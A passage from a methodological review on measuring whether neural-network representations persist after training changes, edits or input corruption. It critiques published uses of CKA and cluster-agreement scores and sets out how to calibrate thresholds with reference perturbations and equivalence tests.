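Sooroshyari and colleagues accept the theoretical objection and describe replicability as necessary but not sufficient for finding real patterns. A test of persistence needs replicability for a simpler reason. If the clusters change without the perturbation, a change after it is weak evidence of an effect. The clusters don't have to be real patterns if the claim is only that the same inputs still group together. When repeated clusterings of the unperturbed representation agree poorly, more restarts, fewer clusters or a consensus partition may improve agreement. If none of these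 works, as with the inputs on the circle, it is better to use a measure that doesn't divide a continuous cloud into clusters.

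## Results of published before-and-after studies

Researchers have taken similar CKA scores as evidence both that representations are alike and that they differ. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) concludes from scores of about 0.68 to 0.80 that a network largely kept its pairwise geometry. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) concludes from a mean score of 0.86 that pairs of networks had not converged on the same representation. Neither study measured a repeat level, so it is hard to tell which of these scores is high for its setting.

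### A network that keeps learning

Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks without losing performance on the earlier ones. Si and Qin trained ResNet-18, an image classifier whose layers form four stages, on 100 ImageNet classes in 20 tasks of five classes each. After every task, they passed the same held-out images from the first task through the network. They computed CKA on networks trained with experience replay, which mixes stored images of earlier classes into the training data for each new task.

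Each row of their activation matrices holds all of a stage's outputs for one image, scaled to a length of 1. They then computed standard linear CKA. The scaling prevents a few images with very long activation vectors from dominating the score.

In stages 2 to 4, CKA between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97. Between the first checkpoint and the last, 19 tasks later, it was still about 0.68 to 0.80, with more change in the deeper stages. The correlation between an image's old and new activation vectors fell much further than CKA did. Si and Qin conclude that much of the drift approximately preserves pairwise geometry, as a rotation would.

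The slow decline supports this reading. If each task had changed the geometry in a new random direction, the scores of successive steps would roughly multiply, so 19 steps would give 0.56 at 0.97 per step and 0.07 at 0.87 per step. Much of the difference between neighbouring checkpoints therefore did not accumulate, perhaps because replay kept training the network to separate the original five classes.

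Stage 1 differed in that its CKA was only about 0.64 between neighbouring checkpoints and varied a lot between networks, although the correlations of single vectors suggest that early stages are more stable than later ones. A pattern of activation common to all images could explain the disagreement. If such a pattern made up 90 per cent of each vector's squared length, old and new vectors would correlate at about 0.9 even after everything specific to each image had changed. CKA would depend only on the remaining 10 per cent, because centring removes the common pattern.

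Si and Qin do not state the number of test images, and each row is very long, with about 25,000 activations at stage 4 and 200,000 at stage 1. Small-sample bias could therefore have raised the scores. If unrelated data scored 0.3, for example, a measured 0.68 would correspond to a true CKA of about 0.54. Computing debiased CKA, or CKA with shuffled rows, would show whether the scores were inflated.

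Si and Qin also trained networks without replay, which quickly lost the ability to do the earlier tasks, but they report CKA only for the networks with replay. If the networks without replay also scored 0.7, the score would do little to explain why replay preserves performance. Training a network further on the old tasks alone would be another useful baseline, because it would show how much CKA falls when there is nothing new to learn.

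In a separate experiment, Si and Qin penalized changes to the first task's activations in stages 3 and 4. Stronger penalties reduced the drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but lowered accuracy on new tasks.

### Similar accuracy after different training histories

Mutlu compared pairs of small image classifiers that started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, with the batches in the same order.

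Mutlu computed linear CKA on 2,000 test images at the second convolutional layer, averaged over image positions, and at the 128-unit layer before the output. The published score is 1 minus the mean of the two CKA values. The next table shows the mean CKA, converted back from that score. "Matched" means that both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and that their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

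| Comparison | Pairs | Updates on shared data | Mean CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in opposite orders, matched | 16 | up to 10,000 | 0.86 |
| Digits in opposite orders, all pairs | 20 | 10,000 | 0.85 |
| Digits in opposite orders, longer run | 5 | 50,000 | 0.81 |
| Upright and rotated digits in opposite orders, matched | 5 | up to 10,000 | 0.84 |

Long shared training did not make the representations more similar. In the longer training run, CKA was 0.85 after 10,000 updates and 0.81 after 50,000, though five pairs are too few to establish a steady decline. With the rotated digits, both networks practised all ten classes from the start, so the difference cannot be explained by one network starting some classes later.

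The networks had lost similar amounts of class information. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the 128-unit layer with 500 examples per digit, their accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points on average between the two histories. With 25 examples per digit, the difference was about 1 point and was not statistically significant.

The paired networks also behaved differently despite their similar accuracy. After 10,000 updates their average error rates were 1.40 and 1.52 per cent, and they gave different answers on 2.74 per cent of images. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so these error rates allow at most about 2.9 per cent disagreement. If Mutlu measured all three figures on the same images, the networks made mostly different mistakes. Part of the difference in representation may therefore accompany a difference in behaviour that overall accuracy does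 not measure.

Small-sample bias matters little here because there were far more images than units. The study lacks a control group of network pairs that learned the digits in the same order but with differently shuffled batches. Small differences early in training can lead networks to different solutions, so these pairs might also reach a CKA of 0.86. The score would then reflect ordinary variation between training runs rather than an effect of task order. If the control pairs reached 0.98, the case for a lasting effect of task order would be much stronger.

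Mutlu also tested a possible cause by replacing the network's ReLU activation function with a version that still passes a small signal for negative inputs. After 50,000 updates, mean CKA was 0.89 with this version and 0.85 with ReLU at the same learning rate. CKA was higher with the replacement in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Mutlu treats the result as preliminary.

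### Linear and non-linear concept erasure

Concept erasure can leave CKA high or reduce it to 0.2, with the activations about equally useful for another task in either case. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) edited fixed activations from an image classifier and the language model BERT, after reducing each dataset to 128 principal components. After each edit, they computed standard linear CKA between the original and edited activations of 5,794 to 8,136 test inputs, enough to make small-sample bias negligible.

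The task in the Waterbirds dataset is to distinguish land birds from waterbirds, and the concept to erase is the background. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds appear against the background typical of their kind. Pont and Garth measured the accuracy of newly trained linear classifiers, both overall and on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Several linear methods kept CKA between 0.85 and 0.86, and overall accuracy fell only from 89 to about 85 per cent, but worst-group accuracy fell from 57 to between 14 and 28 per cent. The failure was concentrated in the birds with an unusual background, so a researcher who checked only CKA and overall accuracy could easily have missed it.

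The next table shows results for Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the concept is whether a comment mentions gender or sexual orientation. LEACE is a linear erasure method and Obliviator is a non-linear one. "Disentangling" is Pont and Garth's non-linear step, which separates the task from the concept before another method erases the concept. The last column shows how well a small neural network can still predict the concept, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

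| Edit | CKA | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy | Concept still readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53% | 72% | 43 |
| LEACE | about 0.99 | 53% | 68% | 36 |
| Obliviator | 0.17 | 53% | 64% | 21 |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 0.89–0.90 | 61% | 65% | 38 |
| Disentangling, then Obliviator | 0.43 | 60% | 65% | 34 |

LEACE and Obliviator gave the same worst-group accuracy, although their CKA scores differed by 0.82. Pont and Garth cite the linear methods' results on Jigsaw as another case of high CKA despite serious damage to worst-group accuracy. But that accuracy was only 53 per cent before any edit, so Waterbirds is better evidence for their point.

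An edit can rearrange most of a representation's geometry, and so lower CKA, without erasing the concept it targets. On a set of biographies of surgeons and nurses, Obliviator lowered CKA to 0.20 and stopped linear classifiers from detecting the person's gender, but a small neural network could still predict it with a balanced accuracy of about 97 per cent.

The variance of the erased concept probably explains much of the difference in CKA between datasets. If erasure deleted exactly one principal component, a CKA of 0.86 would mean that the component held 26 per cent of the summed squared variances, and a CKA of 0.99 would mean that it held 2 per cent. The linear methods don't delete exactly one component, but the calculation shows how the same operation can give very different scores depending on the concept's variance.

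Pont and Garth compare many erasure methods, but their CKA analysis doesn't include random edits that remove as much variance as the erasure, which would be a useful control. If random edits lowered CKA by the same amount but preserved worst-group accuracy, the damage would come from the specific direction the method removed.

### Corrupted text

When only the inputs change, rerunning a frozen network on the clean inputs normally gives a CKA of exactly 1, because the activations are the same. A comparison therefore needs some other perturbation of known severity. Chan and colleagues include one for language models.

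The researchers corrupted 5, 30 or 50 per cent of each of 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. CKA generally fell as the corruption rate rose. The next table gives two measures of GPT-2's behaviour at 30 per cent corruption. Output divergence is the normalised edit distance between the texts the model generates from clean and corrupted input. Loss is higher when the model assigns less probability to the actual next token. It was 3.92 for clean text.

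| Corruption | Output divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Typing errors | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Of the corruptions, random characters and typing errors produced the lowest CKA and the most divergent output, but random tokens produced the highest loss. CKA therefore agrees more with output divergence than with loss, though displaced rows may account for part of the low CKA.

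The most informative result comes from Chan and colleagues, who compared random token replacements with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find replacements that raise its loss. Both methods replaced tokens at the same positions. With 30 per cent of tokens replaced, HotFlip gave a lower CKA, a higher loss (11.03 against 8.52) and slightly more divergent output. The choice of replacement therefore affects the representation even when the amount of changed text is the same. The CKA comparison covers only GPT-2, but the difference in behaviour also appeared in three larger GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models.

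Before computing CKA, Chan and colleagues removed the five units with the highest variance in the clean activations from both matrices. This reduces the influence of dominant units, but it has three side effects:

- A unit that becomes dominant only after the corruption stays in the comparison, because the selection uses the clean activations.
- The score is no longer invariant to rotation, since a rotation would change which units have the highest variance.
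- The remaining variance is usually spread more evenly, which raises the effective dimension and with it the small-sample bias.

The bias could be substantial if each score covers a single passage, because a passage has only 128 rows and GPT-2 has 768 units per layer. Chan and colleagues report neither debiased scores nor scores with shuffled rows. They give the CKA scores for the six corruptions only as a heat map, so the scores are hard to correct or compare with those from other studies.

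### Artefacts in MRI scans

Small-sample bias is a greater concern for brain scans. In *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) used scans from 95 people with brain tumours to compare standard linear CKA across five pretrained encoders. These networks each turn a whole scan into one list of 512 to 2,048 numbers. The researchers simulated seven artefacts at five settings. Some affected the image directly, such as noise, blur and uneven brightness. Others affected its frequencies, such as spikes, which produce stripes across the image, and ghosting, which produces displaced copies of the head.

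3DINO, an encoder pretrained on scans of many organs, had the highest CKA overall. BrainIAC, pretrained only on brain MRI, scored low for most artefacts and near zero for those that act on frequencies. NeuroVFM, pretrained on 5.24 million scans, was stable under several artefacts but not under spikes. Mielcarz and colleagues conclude that neither more training data nor specialisation in brain scans guarantees robustness.

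The ranking may partly reflect CKA's upward bias in small samples. With 95 inputs and independent units of equal variance, unrelated representations would have a CKA of 0.84 at 512 units and 0.96 at 2,048. The real bias is smaller and can differ between encoders, because it depends on each encoder's effective dimension. 3DINO also had the highest RankMe, a measure of how evenly the variation is spread over directions, so its scores may have been inflated more than the others. Shuffling the patients separately for each encoder would show how much of 3DINO's lead remains after accounting for this bias.

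A few outlying scans could also explain some of the very low scores, which recomputing CKA without them would test.

RankMe changed little in many cases where CKA fell sharply. Mielcarz and colleagues infer that the artefacts rearranged the scans' representations without confining them to fewer directions. RankMe alone is therefore a poor test of persistence, because a new arrangement can have the same spread as the old one.

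They also ran a separate program that divides each scan into tissue types and tumour, and measured how much its output overlapped before and after corruption. Ghosting had the greatest effect, lowering the overlap from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest, but it hardly changed the CKA of three of the five encoders. The program does not use any of these encoders, so this disagreement does not show that CKA missed a loss of information. Testing that would require a classifier trained on each encoder's own activations.

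A second scan of the same patient would be a natural baseline. If CKA between two ordinary scans were 0.9, an artefact that lowered it to 0.88 would matter less than it would appear to from that score alone.

### What cluster scores could add

None of the five studies reports ARI or NMI alongside CKA, but two make claims about groups that a cluster score could test. Si and Qin used UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together, to show that the five original classes stayed grouped as the network learned new tasks. They acknowledge that these plots are only qualitative. A researcher could test this claim quantitatively by clustering the stage-4 activations into five groups at the first and last checkpoints and computing ARI, but would also need to measure the repeat level.

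The Jaccard index could show which of the five groups had changed, but its values are not interchangeable with ARI values. Suppose each group has 100 images, and 80 images in each group stay together while the other 20 spread evenly over the other four groups. Each group's Jaccard index is 80/120, or 0.67, while ARI for the whole partition is 0.56. After a complete shuffle, an old and a new group share about 20 images by chance, so their Jaccard index is about 0.11, while ARI averages 0. Choosing the best match among the five new groups raises this chance level slightly.

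UMAP showed separate groups of corrupted scans for NeuroVFM, although its CKA stayed high under several artefacts. Mielcarz and colleagues note that a shift of all scans together can produce this pattern. Such a shift would matter to a hospital that wants to keep using a classifier trained on clean scans. A more revealing test of the MRI encoders would therefore reuse the centroids of the clean scans when clustering the corrupted ones.

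### How similar scores receive different readings

The studies interpret CKA against different references, as the next table shows.

| Study | Change | CKA | Main reference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and Qin | 19 further tasks | 0.68–0.80 | Correlation of single activation vectors | Geometry largely preserved |
| Mutlu | Opposite order of early training | 0.86 | Perfect agreement | Representations still differ |
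| Pont and Garth | Linear erasure on Waterbirds | 0.85–0.86 | Worst-group accuracy | Geometry mostly preserved, task performance damaged |
| Chan and colleagues | Corrupted text | heat map only | Other corruptions, including matched random edits | Effects depend on the corruption and the measure |
| Mielcarz and colleagues | MRI artefacts | high to near 0 | Other encoders | Robustness depends on the encoder and the artefact |

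A score of 0.86 looks low compared with perfect agreement, but high if the activation vectors have changed almost completely. The contrast looks larger because Mutlu reports 0.139 as a residual difference, while Si and Qin report their lower CKA values as similarities. The networks, layers and inputs also differ, so a lower CKA in one study does not prove that its representations changed more.

When the inputs come from classes that the network has learned to separate, differences between classes can dominate the Gram matrix. Suppose the differences between ten class means account for 65 per cent of the variance, spread evenly over nine directions, and differences within classes account for the rest, spread over 50 other directions. If a change replaced all the differences within classes with unrelated ones, CKA would still be about 0.95, apart from small-sample bias.

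Si and Qin's replay networks are still trained on the original classes, and Mutlu's networks all learn the same ten digits, so much of their CKA could come from separating the same classes. Recomputing debiased CKA after subtracting each class's mean from its rows in both matrices would show whether the relations between images of the same class had also persisted.

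## Setting a threshold for persistence

A threshold for persistence has to come from the same layer, inputs and clustering settings as the score. Researchers have published cutoffs for CKA, ARI and the Jaccard index, but for other purposes, such as finding the layers that a prompt affects. A more reliable threshold comes from altering the same network in ways whose effects are known and measuring how the score changes.

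### The 0.95 cutoff for CKA

Usama and Chang counted a language model's layer as affected by a system prompt if its CKA was below 0.95. They tested 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model processed the same 100 general queries without a system prompt and then with each of 20 system prompts. The table gives the average share of affected layers in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

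| Type of prompt | Example | Affected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | act as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | answer only in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | act as a physics professor | 26.2% |
| Safety | refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | act as a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The models also differed widely. Averaged over all prompts, the share was 3.6 per cent in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 68.8 per cent in OLMo-2-7B.

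Usama and Chang justify the 0.95 cutoff by reporting that "split-half" CKA with identical prompts averages 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They place the cutoff about 300 standard deviations below this baseline, but the correct figure is about 16, which is still a large gap. They also don't explain what varies in the baseline. The same model given the same prompt and query should produce the same activations, and so a CKA of 1. If the halves are instead two parts of a query, they contain different tokens and have no matching rows for CKA to compare.

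The share of affected layers depends heavily on the cutoff. At 0.90 it ranges from 0 to 54.5 per cent across models, and at 0.99 from 10.3 to 81.8 per cent. The order of the models hardly changes, with rank correlations above 0.95 between the ranking at a cutoff of 0.95 and those at the other cutoffs. The 0.95 cutoff is therefore adequate for ranking models, but it doesn't mark a natural boundary between changed and unchanged layers.

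The cutoff also doesn't transfer to other sample sizes. Usama and Chang compute standard CKA with the tokens of a single query as rows, so small-sample bias could be large. For a query of 20 tokens and a layer with an effective dimension of 20, unrelated data would score about 0.49, and a measured CKA of 0.95 would correspond to a true value of about 0.90. With 10,000 inputs the bias would be negligible, so the same cutoff would be about twice as strict. Effective dimension also varies between layers and models, so this bias may explain some of the differences between models.

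### What the affected layers do

Usama and Chang used activation patching, which replaces a layer's activations with those from another run, to test whether the layers with low CKA matter for behaviour. They ran each model with a system prompt and patched in activations from the run without one. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the five layers with the lowest CKA had a larger effect on the amount of code in the answers to ten programming queries than patching the five with the highest.

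This supports CKA's ranking of layers but not the cutoff. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, only about one of the 28 layers fell below 0.95 for a typical prompt, so most of the five patched layers were probably above it, yet the model still passed the test.

Models with more affected layers tended to give more varied answers under different prompts (a rank correlation of 0.76). But a model's answers could still vary a good deal when few of its layers were affected. Only 4.2 per cent of SmolLM2-1.7B's layers were affected, yet its answers differed by an average of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for OLMo-2-7B.

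Linear probes gave a different result from CKA. They identified the prompt type from the change in activations with a mean accuracy of 97.8 per cent, against 21 per cent for chance, and exceeded 85 per cent at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions without restructuring their computation.

A prompt could produce the same result by adding one vector to every token's activations. Centring removes the vector, so CKA stays at 1, but a probe can still read it. Such a shift can matter for behaviour. Usama and Chang cite research by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in activation space that controls refusal. A CKA near 1 therefore doesn't show that a safety prompt has only a shallow effect. The queries are also general, and few are likely to call for a refusal.

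Their claim that restrictive and permissive instructions use nearly identical pathways has a similar weakness. It rests on a mean correlation of 0.997 between two curves, one for each prompt, that show the CKA at each layer between the prompted run and a run with no system prompt. Two prompts that shifted the activations by equal amounts in opposite directions could produce the same curve. Computing CKA between the two prompted runs would compare them directly, although detecting a shift common to all inputs would still require a probe.

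### Verbal grades for ARI

*A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients* gives ARI thresholds of 0.65 for fair agreement, 0.80 for good and 0.90 for excellent. Researchers usually attribute these grades to Steinley, who examined the index under many conditions in a 2004 article on cluster validation. Researchers in that field typically check an algorithm's clusters against known groups.

A before-and-after test compares two noisy partitions, whereas a comparison with known groups has only one. Suppose the clusterings of X and Y each recover the same underlying groups with an ARI of 0.80, and each scatters a random set of inputs among the clusters. Under the earlier model of random shuffling, the two scores multiply, so the ARI between the clusterings is about 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. By the published grades, both clusterings are good, but their agreement with each other falls below "fair".

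The grades also depend on the number of clusters. If a perturbation splits one cluster in half and leaves the others unchanged, ARI is 0.75 with two equal clusters, 0.91 with four and 0.97 with ten. The same split is therefore graded fair with two clusters and excellent with ten.

Steinley's article also provides a significance test for ARI. A significant result shows only that agreement is better than chance.

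### Jaccard cutoffs for single clusters

Hennig's cutoffs for his bootstrap scores appear in R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for his software:

| Mean Jaccard index | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable cluster |
| 0.75 or more | Generally expected of a valid, stable cluster |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Possible pattern, but its exact members are very doubtful |
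| Below 0.60 | Cluster not to be trusted |

A cluster counts as dissolved in a single resample if its index is 0.5 or less. The manual cites theoretical support for this value and presents the other thresholds as guidelines.

These values apply to the bootstrap. When the software draws an input several times, it keeps only one copy by default, so each sample contains about 63 per cent of the inputs. A mean of 0.75 describes how well a cluster survives leaving out about a third of the data. Fine-tuning and pruning are different kinds of change, and the guidelines do not relate the index to lost information.

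The Jaccard index expected by chance also depends on cluster size. If a cluster contains 90 per cent of the inputs both before and after an unrelated regrouping, the expected index between the two versions is about 0.82, which exceeds 0.75. With ten equal clusters, the expected index between an old and a new cluster is only about 0.05. Each cluster's score after a perturbation is therefore best compared with its own chance and repeat levels.

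### Calibrating the score with reference perturbations

Ding and colleagues compared deleted principal components with a change of random seed, which gave them one damaging change and one that they expected to be mostly harmless. A researcher can extend this design to set a threshold for a particular test:

1. State what is supposed to persist: coordinates, pairwise geometry, groups, usable information or behaviour. Choose CKA for pairwise geometry and ARI for groups.
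2. Measure the chance level and repeat level with the same layer, inputs and clustering settings.
3. Make several changes that should be harmless and several that should be damaging, each at a range of strengths.
4. After each change, compute the score and measure its effect on a probe or on behaviour.
5. Plot the score against the strength of the change and against the loss of performance.
6. Decide how much loss is acceptable, and set the tolerance from the plots.
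7. Compute the score for the perturbation of interest.

Suitable harmless changes include storing the weights at slightly lower precision or training for a few more steps on the original data. A different training seed is a suitable reference only when the claim is about retrained networks. Damaging changes include deleting principal components, removing the direction that a probe uses and adding noise.

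The researcher has to check both kinds. Ding and colleagues found that changing the seed sometimes alters accuracy, so assuming the change is harmless could make the tolerance too loose.

Noise gives CKA a convenient scale. Shuffle the rows of the centred activations, multiply them by s and add them to the original matrix. The added noise then has the same pattern of variances and correlations as the activations. With enough inputs to make small-sample effects negligible,

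CKA ≈ 1 / (1 + s²)

| Noise relative to activations (s) | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 |

If noise is spread over all directions in proportion to their variance, a CKA of 0.95 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation about 23 per cent of the activations' own. A probe or behavioural test is needed to show whether a network can tolerate that much noise. The 23 per cent figure is a poor guide to damage confined to one small component.

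Suppose the researcher will accept a loss of at most 2 percentage points in a probe's accuracy. For each damaging reference, they find the score at which the loss reaches 2 points. The tolerance should be at least as high as the highest of these scores, and the harmless references should score above the tolerance.

Sometimes no cutoff separates harmless changes from harmful ones. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, CKA was far lower after a harmless exchange of scales than after the loss of a unit, so any cutoff that accepted the exchange would also accept the loss. In that case, a better measure would be how well Y predicts X on held-out inputs.

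Ding and colleagues correlated each score with differences in accuracy, measuring all differences from the most accurate representation. A less accurate reference can be misleading, because two poor models may make different mistakes and differ more from each other than either does from a good model.

The tolerance needs recalibrating whenever the layer, preprocessing, number of inputs or number of clusters changes. Fixing it before step 7 prevents the researcher from choosing a value that gives the preferred answer.

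### Intervals from resampled inputs

A score from one set of inputs needs an interval showing how much it might differ with other inputs of the same kind. According to Mucha in *Assessment of Stability in Partitional Clustering Using Resampling Techniques*, the most general way to study the stability of k-means is to estimate the sampling distributions of ARI and the average Jaccard index.

Random halves drawn without replacement avoid duplicate rows. For scores that behave roughly like averages, the standard deviation across, say, 200 halves also estimates the standard error of the full-sample score. Each half contains fewer inputs, which increases the spread, but its overlap with the full sample reduces the spread by about the same amount.

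Sampling with replacement affects the scores differently:

- For CKA, the copies bring back most of the small-sample bias, as noted earlier.
- For ARI, k-means puts identical copies in the same cluster both before and after the perturbation, which adds pairs that are certain to agree. With 1,000 inputs these are about 1 per cent of the pairs that share a cluster if there are ten equal clusters, and about 10 per cent if there are 100.
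- For the Jaccard index, the result depends on whether the software counts copies separately.

Software settings can make published stability scores hard to compare. Hennig's software removes duplicate data points by default, whereas Suleimenov and colleagues kept them in both the clustering and the evaluation. Their four clusters score high under either method, but a borderline cluster might meet the threshold under only one of them.

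### Testing for sameness

Small or noisy samples can hide a large difference, so a test that finds no significant difference does not show that two things are the same. In Usama and Chang's results, the average shares of affected layers were 7.3 and 4.9 per cent for safety and minimal prompts. They report p = 1.000 for this difference and describe the effects as statistically indistinguishable.

The p-value looks more conclusive than it is because it was adjusted with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. Five types of prompt form ten pairs, so if the correction covered all ten, any original p-value of 0.1 or more would become 1.000.

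An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a stated margin. The researcher claims equivalence only if they can reject that assumption. For a test at the 5 per cent level, the researcher checks that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

Suppose a difference of up to 5 percentage points between safety and minimal prompts is unimportant. If this difference varied across the 14 models with a standard deviation of 8 points (an illustrative figure), the 90% interval for the mean difference would run from about −1.4 to 6.2 points. The interval includes 0, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends beyond 5, so the data don't establish equivalence. Fourteen models would then be too few to tell whether the difference is important.

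Suleimenov and colleagues came close to an equivalence test when they applied their blood-test clusters to new records. They set a benchmark of 5 percentage points for the change in each cluster's share of the records. The largest change was −3.87 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.11 to −2.63. They report that the estimate met the benchmark but the interval extended beyond it.

The corresponding 90 per cent interval would run from about −4.9 to −2.8. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the change would be significantly different from zero and also significantly smaller than 5 points. Both can be true because a large sample can detect a change that is too small to matter. But the researchers chose the benchmark after completing a first version of the analysis, and they describe it as exploratory.

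Their results also show why the margin needs a suitable scale. The smallest cluster's share grew by only 1.88 percentage points, well within the benchmark, but that was a 44 per cent increase. The change would have exceeded a margin set relative to cluster size.

In a test of persistence, usually only a drop in similarity matters, so the researcher can use a one-sided test. This requires the lower end of the 90 per cent interval for the score to exceed the tolerance. If the interval includes the tolerance, the result is inconclusive. If the whole interval is below the tolerance, the property has changed by more than the researcher will accept.

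### When CKA and ARI disagree

CKA and ARI respond to different changes, so using both helps narrow down the cause. In the table, "high" and "low" mean above and below the tolerance from the reference perturbations. ARI compares separate clusterings of X and Y.

| CKA | ARI | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The main geometry and groups persisted. A loss in small components or a shift of all inputs together may remain hidden. | Train new probes for the properties of interest. Apply the old probes to detect a shift. Test behaviour. |
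| High | Low | The clustering is unstable, k is unsuitable, or a small component that separated some groups has disappeared. | Measure the repeat level of X and Y, inspect the contingency table and vary k. Train a probe to distinguish the groups that merged. |
| Low | High | The groups moved relative to one another, some directions changed scale, or the geometry within groups changed. | Recompute CKA without outliers and within each group. Predict X from Y on held-out inputs. Check whether new probes still work. |
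| Low | Low | The representation changed substantially, strong unrelated activity appeared, or the rows no longer match. | Check the row matching first. Then predict X from Y, train new probes and test behaviour. |

Probes and behavioural tests can give different results too. If a new probe still works but the model's answers have changed, the information is available, though the rest of the network may no longer use it the same way. If the answers are unchanged but a probe fails, the model may not have needed that information for the tested inputs, or may encode it in a form a linear probe can't read.

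### A worked decision

In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes a language model on medical questions and claims that 1,200 general texts still fall into the same 12 topic groups. The developer clusters the texts' activations from before and after fine-tuning, and the two clusterings have an ARI of 0.55. By the published grades, this is below even fair agreement.

Repeated clusterings of the original activations agree with one another at an ARI of only 0.61, as do repeated clusterings of the new activations. Shuffling the texts gives an ARI of about 0. The ARI of 0.55 between the original and new clusterings is therefore 90 per cent of the repeat level (0.55/0.61).

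If the algorithm and the fine-tuning each scatter randomly chosen texts across clusters, their effects on ARI multiply. Fine-tuning then accounts for a factor of 0.90, which in the shuffling model corresponds to scattering about 5 per cent of the texts, or 60 of the 1,200.

Before computing this result, the developer ran reference perturbations with the same texts and settings:

| Reference change | Loss in topic-probe accuracy | ARI relative to repeat level |
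|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision weights | 0 points | 0.98 |
| Further training on general text | 0.3 points | 0.94 |
| Deleting principal components | 3 points | 0.83 |

The developer considers a loss of 3 points unacceptable and sets the tolerance at 0.85. Recomputing both the score and the repeat level on random halves of the texts gives a standard error of 0.025 for the ratio of 0.90. The lower end of the 90 per cent interval is about 0.86, so the result passes.

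The sample size affects this decision. With 150 texts, the standard error would be about 0.07 and the lower end of the interval about 0.78, so the developer couldn't claim persistence even though the ratio would no longer differ significantly from 1. With 1,200 texts, the change is statistically significant and still within the tolerance.

If fine-tuning had changed the repeat level, the expected ARI with no other change would be the square root of the product of the two repeat levels, under the same model of random scattering. For example, if the new activations had a repeat level of 0.50, the expected ARI would be √(0.61 × 0.50), or 0.55, so unstable clustering alone could explain the observed score. However, the drop from 0.61 to 0.50 would suggest that fine-tuning had made the groups less distinct.

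A ratio also becomes unreliable when the repeat level is low. An ARI of 0.09 is 90 per cent of a repeat level of 0.10, but neither clustering would be a reliable guide to which texts belong together. Even a repeat level of 0.61 leaves room for improvement, so the developer could try more restarts or a consensus partition.

The developer also needs to check each cluster before making a claim about all 12 topics. Each topic has about 100 texts, so if most of the 60 scattered texts came from one topic, that topic could have lost more than half its members. The Jaccard index for each cluster would show this, and a probe trained on that topic would show whether the model could still distinguish it from the others.
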